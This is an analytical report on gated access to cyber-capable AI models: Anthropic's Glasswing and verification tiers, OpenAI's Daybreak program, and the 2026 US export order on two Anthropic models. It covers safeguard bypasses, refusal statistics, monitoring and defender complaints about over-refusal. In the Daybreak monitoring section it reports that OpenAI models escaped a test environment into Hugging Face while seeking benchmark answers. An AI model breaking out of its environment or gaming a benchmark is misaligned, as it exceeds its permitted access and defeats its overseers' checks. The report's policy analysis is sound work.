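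Anthropic said it was holding the model back because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and repeated this on June 2. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had allowed only a handful of organizations to use such a model. The safeguards may have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop them, but outsiders had no way to check.

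Still, a company that wanted to profit from scarcity would have kept the model scarce for longer. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the current version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as its public counterpart. Anthropic certainly gained publicity from the launch, and perhaps some large customers, but the danger could still be real. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

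### Many flaws found, few known fixes

Anthropic published its first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), reporting that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic-handling systems, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

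The headline figure counts what partners found in software that is often private, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how reliable the findings are. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (about 62%) high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's severity ratings and the same share held up, their 10,000 serious flaws would be closer to 6,200.

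Patching went slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the about 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is published. Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

By October the totals were much larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the partners' figure comes from a survey of only 33 organizations, and mentions more than 9,300 patches. If the patch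 count applies to the whole total and each patch fixes one vulnerability, defenders had fixed about 7% of them.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher than the survey suggests. The 33 partners in the survey are about a sixth of the roughly 200 total, so assuming that the other partners found as many flaws each would give a multiple of five or six. They may well have found fewer, because organizations with impressive results have more reason to answer a survey, and most of the 150 newcomers started only in June or later.

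Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck carried out the main independent check, analyzing Anthropic's public records in November. He found that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings but had entered only 7,349 in its public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Status in the ledger, early November 2026 | Entries |
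|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the 5,276 real and distinct flaws. This figure is slightly unfair to the project, because Anthropic had added 4,613 of the entries since September. But even if all 217 fixes belong to the roughly 2,700 older entries, only 8% of those are fixed, and many are past the 90-day mark. The ledger misses fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. It also appears to cover only open-source software, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft or Cisco did with their own code.

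Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. This is much worse than the 91% from May. One project isn't enough to judge by, and Anthropic now sends many unverified reports to maintainers who ask for everything in bulk, which might explain part of the difference.

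There is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but little that open-source software has become much safer. Companies can fix their own code as fast as they are willing to pay engineers to do it, but volunteer-run projects can't. In August Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching. The fund seems likely to help these projects more than free use of the model, since they already have more reports of flaws than they can handle.

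### One organization, many accounts

VKTR reported that an unauthorized group gained access to the model within days of the April launch. Anthropic had by then approved only about 50 organizations and had picked them as carefully as any developer is likely to. But a developer that approves an organization also trusts everyone the organization gives access to, including employees and contractors the developer doesn't know, any of whom may lose or share a password.

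Suppose each of 50 partners gives 40 people access, and one account in a thousand ends up in the wrong hands. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2,000 accounts is about 86%. With 200 partners on the same terms, it is almost certain. Limiting each of the 200 partners to 25 people would cut the number of accounts from 8,000 to 5,000, but the risk would still be above 99%. If better login security then reduced the rate to one account in 20,000, the risk would fall to about 22%. At this point, whoever selects the partners gains more from controlling accounts than from examining the organizations more closely.

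Anthropic can close a stolen account, but the intruder would still know about any flaws they had already found, so the damage depends largely on how quickly Anthropic notices the theft.

### From invitation to application

The vetted users got Mythos 5 in June, on the same day the public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both that month under a US export order and later restored it. The current version, Mythos 5.2, dates from November 9. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is available to security teams and to life scientists, who apply through a separate program.

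Security teams can now apply as well. On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which previously relaxed safeguards on its less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
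| Red Team | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten cyberattack challenges, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Most of the danger therefore comes with the step from Defense to Red Team, where Anthropic's checks also become much stricter. An individual can get Defense access with a passport, a description of their work and basic account security. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or public credit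 for a flaw it discovered. Using both a light check and a strict one is sensible, because honest applicants who fail the strict check can still do most defensive work.

The new rules also require Red Team applicants to declare that they use phishing-resistant logins, run background checks, and let staff work only on devices the organization controls. Anthropic has to take the background checks largely on trust, but its software enforces some of the other rules. For example, if an organization on Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also keeps usage records for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some customers with an existing exemption may keep using the models without any retention.

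Reselling access, which could let in users Anthropic didn't select, requires separate permission. A security firm may use Claude on a client's systems and hand over a finished report, but the client may not send requests to the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

All this is much closer to licensing than the original invitations were, although Anthropic can still refuse an applicant that has the listed evidence, or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. The top tier has changed least. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no deadline. Applicants must show that they are authorized to attack critical systems, not just that they operate them, and explain what Red Team access doesn't let them do. Existing Glasswing members didn't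 have to show any of this, because Anthropic moved them into the Specialized tier with no new approval for the models they already use. A company invited in April because millions of people rely on its software may therefore now have wider permissions than it could get by applying.

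## Access by application: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI offers much the same kind of access as Anthropic, but it has accepted applications from the start. Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, and is now called Daybreak. Individuals apply with a government identity document and a hardware security key, and organizations apply with a form. OpenAI may reject either without giving a reason.

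### From a pilot to Daybreak

The program began alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was then OpenAI's most capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer or a thief. OpenAI ran classifiers to flag suspicious requests and expected them to get in the way of some honest security work. Individuals who verified their identity, a form of licensing, would run into fewer of these obstacles. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only program.

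On April 14, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and said it would be neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, found it "difficult to follow".

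Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants. Seven were banks. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the eleven partners Anthropic had named for Glasswing, so the two methods produced rather similar lists of prominent participants. The full memberships may differ more, because companies tend to publicize their best-known customers. OpenAI also gave part of a $10 million fund of usage credits to smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

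### Models trained to refuse less

OpenAI can switch off its classifiers for an approved account, but some refusals come from the model's training, and OpenAI has to train the model further to change those.

With the April expansion, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. It could also analyze compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, without the source code. Defenders do this to check suspect files for malware, but attackers do it to look for flaws, so OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. US agencies could not use it at launch, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, although OpenAI soon gave it to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes for evaluation.

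The extra training made a large difference in later models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the classifiers off. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for vetted specialists, completed 57.3%. Researchers had complained about the requests it failed to complete, and the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

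### What each tier unlocks

In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows how OpenAI described them in November.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Businesses |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Confirming flaws, analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits |
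| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | The same four, plus GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models |
| Specialized cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue is barely different from an ordinary account for advanced attack work, as the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% shows. Anthropic's Defense tier is similar, since its safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempted attacks. Both companies reserve most of the dangerous capabilities for users who pass the stricter check. Blue mainly reduces how often classifiers block legitimate defensive work by mistake. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include a measure of how often these mistakes happen, so it's hard to say how much a Blue member gains.

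Blue covered GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but by November only Red customers got fewer refusals on any of the 6.1 and 6.2 models. Blue members therefore have to choose between a newer model with the standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. If OpenAI keeps excluding Blue from new models, Blue will become less useful with each release.

### Who gets Astra's strongest functions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, was the first model to reach the level the company calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra with the right tools can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out new attacks on its own.

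Organizations in Daybreak got Astra first, and OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reported that both versions had safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the strongest cyber functions would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. By November, the public and Blue members had Astra with standard safeguards, while Red customers could use it with fewer refusals. OpenAI said it was working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue.

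An even smaller group has access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Red customers need separate approval to use it, and those who connect through OpenAI's developer interface can send requests only from approved network addresses.

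The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 per issue. Criminal groups could afford this too, which helps explain the extra approval.

### Applying as an individual

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They first turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They then register at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back.

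OpenAI checks these requirements before it asks for identification, so applicants without a suitable key don't submit identity documents unnecessarily. Persona, an outside verification company, runs the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. The applicant then chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak and waits for the result. OpenAI warns that completing every step doesn't guarantee approval.

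The hardware key became mandatory only this fall. OpenAI first gave existing individual members until September 1 to comply, then moved the deadline to October 1. Members who miss the deadline can still use ChatGPT but return to standard access.

In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organizations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception.

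### Applying as an organization

An organization applies through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, where OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government body or working for one. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the workspace it plans to use. OpenAI may verify the organization rather than each employee, in which case it relies on the employer to know its own staff.

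OpenAI says it weighs four factors: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise of clear, objective criteria. Reviewers can check whether a passport is genuine, but they could easily disagree about whether a regional hospital strengthens the ecosystem. The factor also favors applicants whose work protects many other people. That may be a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it makes the program less like licensing and more like a competition with unpublished scores.

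Signing a contract or buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee access either, so a criminal group can't simply outbid honest applicants.

### The conditions after approval

Daybreak is off by default for approved organizations. An administrator turns it on for particular employees or projects, and everyone else keeps the standard safeguards. In newer versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users also have to turn it on themselves before making a request.

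Members may use Daybreak only for internal security work, and only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A consultant can therefore test a client's network with the client's authorization, but can't resell access, pass a client's requests through their own account, or build the model into a product for clients. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner program.

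In June OpenAI told organizations to reserve a whole workspace for security work. By November a company could keep its existing account and turn Daybreak on only for internal projects. The newer arrangement is easier for a small company, but someone could enable Daybreak for the wrong project by mistake.

### Monitoring

Approval removes only some safeguards. OpenAI can still block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. According to its safety report on Astra, OpenAI has also trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. GPT-6 Cyber has further monitoring, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk work.

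How much OpenAI can see depends on the customer's settings. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, and in April OpenAI warned that it might restrict the setting for its more permissive models. It was particularly concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about who is asking and why. It nevertheless now offers both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud. A project with zero data retention must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

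OpenAI has published very little about the program's results. It says that "thousands" of security professionals take part, but its announcements and help pages for the program give no figures for applications, approvals, refusals or confirmed misuse. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of applicants the check turns away, or whether monitoring has ever caught anyone misusing the models.

### Refusal without appeal

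In August OpenAI told applicants that identity verification allowed no retries or appeals. Its support staff could not overturn or explain a result. Members can, however, report requests they think the system wrongly blocked.

OpenAI also removed Blue access from some people who had already passed, after correcting a technical fault in its verification process that had affected their individual accounts. It apologized and invited those it had emailed to reapply under the current requirements, without promising approval. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts this affected, or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed.

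The rule against retries has some justification, because an attacker who could apply repeatedly with small changes would learn what the check looks for. But an appeal needn't reveal that, since a person could review the documents and correct an obvious mistake, such as a misread name, without explaining how the automatic check works. The program's help pages don't describe how OpenAI suspends members it suspects of misuse, or how those members could contest a suspension.

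Suppose the program has 5,000 members, ten of them malicious, and a monitor that catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. The monitor would flag about 59 accounts, about 50 of them belonging to honest members. If OpenAI closed every flagged account without review, it would remove five or six honest members for each malicious one.

### What an identity check can do

Confirming an applicant's identity doesn't show what they will do. A skilled attacker with no criminal record can pass with a real passport, and other attackers can pay someone to apply for them. An employee may turn malicious long after their company is approved.

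Identity checks are still useful, largely because they make monitoring more effective. Suppose monitoring catches one malicious session in five. An anonymous attacker who loses an account can keep opening new ones. If OpenAI can recognize and block a returning attacker, that attacker completes four sessions on average before being caught and then needs someone else's identity to return. If monitoring catches only one session in fifty, the average rises to 49, and the identity check helps much less.

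Four sessions may be acceptable for Blue, which doesn't allow much attack work. They are less acceptable for Red, where a single session might produce a working exploit that the attacker keeps after losing the account. So it makes sense for OpenAI to check Red applicants more strictly and to add controls during use.

Screening users also does not prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any malicious customer being involved. Shivam writes in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests for the test, and that the models were trying to obtain the answers to a benchmark. An honest Red customer could face the same problem if a model strayed from the system it was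 supposed to test into a neighboring one.

OpenAI's response has been partly technical. It encourages Codex users to have risky actions reviewed automatically before the model carries them out, and it included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters the company wanted the model to follow instructions about what it should and shouldn't touch.

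### Complaints from defenders

Many defenders have complained that frontier models refuse too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In an example OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default model either flags the chat and suggests joining the program, or offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions.

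Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is reasonable for exploit work. A defender sometimes has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it, and a weaker model may be more useful for this than a stronger one that refuses. The complaint is less persuasive for reviewing or patching code, which OpenAI's models will do even for an ordinary account. An easier route to Red for individuals with a public record of responsible work would help these researchers most. Anthropic accepts similar evidence from testing firms.

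Smaller organizations also have less time for forms and account controls than a bank does. Critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can request subsidized use through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. A small commercial security firm doesn't obviously fit any of those groups, although it may compete with the large security companies that OpenAI has already admitted.

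When OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request, it said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. A security researcher who fails the Persona check and gets no explanation could object to Daybreak on similar grounds.

### Privacy and the use of members' work

The identity check has drawn privacy objections since February, when an anonymous blog post claimed to have found signs of a watchlist screening system connected to Persona's checks for OpenAI. Dagens' *Your face for a chatbot?* notes that such screening is common among identity companies and that the post doesn't prove OpenAI sends users' data to the US government. The article also objects that people submit a face and an ID, then get little explanation and no clear way to appeal. That complaint is better supported, because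 it matches OpenAI's own account of the process in August.

A larger dispute began in late October, when OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that from the end of November it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against misuse. The change would apply even to members who had opted out of sharing their data. Security researchers feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with them.

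Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of having their Daybreak use train its models, and that the company would use the data it collected only to prevent abuse. This is reassuring, though the researchers had read the original notice correctly, and it plainly allowed broader use. Their sessions may also contain unpatched flaws in a client's systems, so they have reason to care who can read the records and for how long, even if OpenAI never trains on them. OpenAI needs some of these records to detect misuse, but it could address most of the concern by adding Matin's limit and a deletion deadline to the program's terms.

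## Export licensing: the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the members of their own security programs, but a government can overrule them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the version for vetted users, and Fable 5 is the public version with stronger safeguards. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department allowed named organizations to access Mythos 5, and on June 30 it dropped the license requirement entirely.

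### What counts as an export

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as goods. A company may need a license to send a controlled item abroad or to move it from one foreign country to another.

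An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If an engineer in California gives the source code of a controlled program to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, since the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule on these "deemed exports", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes, applies to any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

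BIS usually sets license requirements through published rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that certain transactions now require a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

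The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item under these laws and to treat access to a model as an export.

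### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government had earlier planned a more conventional system. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of certain advanced models and pre-approved some recipients. It also capped exports of AI chips to particular countries. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the rule exempted open-weight models, whose spread licenses cannot contain.

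The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it stifled American innovation. In June 2026, the administration imposed a license requirement on Anthropic that was in some ways broader. The requirement also covered people who use a model through the developer's servers, whom the 2025 rule would have affected little because it controlled files that can cross a border. Developers could also read the 2025 rule's published conditions before launching a model, whereas Anthropic learned of its license requirement three days after launch.

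### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either one "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard.

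The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. An identity check like OpenAI's might not have solved this, since an ordinary driver's license usually doesn't prove citizenship and many people reach Claude through other companies' products.

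This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which anyone could use, but less so for Mythos 5, which was limited to vetted organizations. Anthropic could perhaps have restored Mythos 5 within days by asking each organization to limit access to citizens and permanent residents, though it would have faced the penalties if one of them failed to do so. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

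### What prompted the order

Accounts differ on what prompted the order, and the letter doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic says the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also described a warning from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. In his account, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

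Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also gave warnings. It mentions a separate concern that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. A member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

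The Amazon report is the best-supported trigger, because Anthropic and Sacks both describe something like it. But it doesn't fully explain the order. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose approved users already had weaker safeguards. Americans could also use the bypass as easily as foreigners. The Korean concern fits the power over foreign military intelligence better, but it doesn't explain the restrictions on Fable 5. The department may have had both concerns and addressed them in one letter.

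The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when officials raised the problem. Both could be true if the warnings came by phone and Anthropic thought them minor. Either way, the letter allowed no time to comply. Six days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when his department had first contacted Anthropic, whether it had given the company a chance to fix the problem, and whether rival models had the same capability.

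### Annex A: a license by name

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in an attachment, Annex A. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to those partners, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
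|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person | License needed for any foreign person |
| June 26 | No license for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own; still needed for everyone else | No change |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including government agencies. A source in a Reuters report carried by Hiru News also said more than 100, while Quartz (2026) reported roughly 100. Many of the companies were already in Project Glasswing, so the government seems to have relied partly on Anthropic's earlier selection. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, and those outside the United States were still cut off.

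In an ordinary export license, the exporter submits an application naming the recipient, and several departments review it. Under Annex A, Anthropic didn't have to apply for each organization. But this is hard to call licensing, because no one stated the conditions. Anthropic described the approved group only as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that no one knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. A hospital left off the list couldn't tell whether it had failed a security test or had never been considered.

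Approving employers rather than individual foreign employees was the most practical part of the arrangement. Suppose each of 100 organizations has 50 people using Mythos 5, ten of them foreign nationals. Approving the organizations takes 100 decisions, while approving each foreign national would take 1,000, plus another for each new one who joined. In return, the government gives up its own check on each person and relies on the employer's, as Anthropic does in Glasswing. The sentence on foreign employees doesn't mention contractors, though, so a listed bank with an outside security team in India would have needed legal advice.

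The June 26 letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 again but left them under the restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The government thus released the more dangerous version first. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted safeguards to prevent misuse by millions of unknown ones.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time". Listed companies therefore couldn't safely plan around their permission to use Mythos 5. A company that rebuilt its security work around the model could lose it because of a government decision about Anthropic, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

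### The withdrawal and Anthropic's promises

On June 30, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

The June 26 letter had mentioned only a general commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The June 30 letter was more specific. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

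Anthropic listed further commitments of its own. It promised to give designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, with its technical staff available during testing. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for joint research. It said it would work toward a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

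Most of these promises are sensible, and some continue work Anthropic was already doing. But the June 12 order covered two models, and the government lifted it in return for commitments about models that didn't yet exist. This is a fairly clear case of hold-up, because Anthropic was losing business every day and had little time to bargain. The government could reply that a new model's risks are easiest to deal with before release, and that an agreement limited to two models would soon have been useless.

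The government also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials before restoring access for the remaining Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a license to do so. A company that has just had two models shut down may well ask for approval even when the law doesn't require it.

### Whether access is an export

The legal argument depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

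The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology under the regulations, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

The second possibility is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include a working exploit. But Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't say which controlled items they could help produce. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it hardly justifies blocking harmless ones, such as spreadsheet help for a Canadian accountant.

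That leaves access to the models. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The department could argue that hosted models are different because a foreign laboratory can distill them. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

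The House also seems to have doubted whether existing export controls cover remote access. In January 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if remote access already counted as an export, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify an existing power.

The department has a further problem with Fable 5 because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. If letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public before the letter arrived, which would make it exempt. If it doesn't count, there was no deemed export. This argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which was never public.

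The cited powers also fit the order badly. One concerns military intelligence in specified countries, yet Lutnick restricted access for citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. The four House members asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and whether the department had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one.

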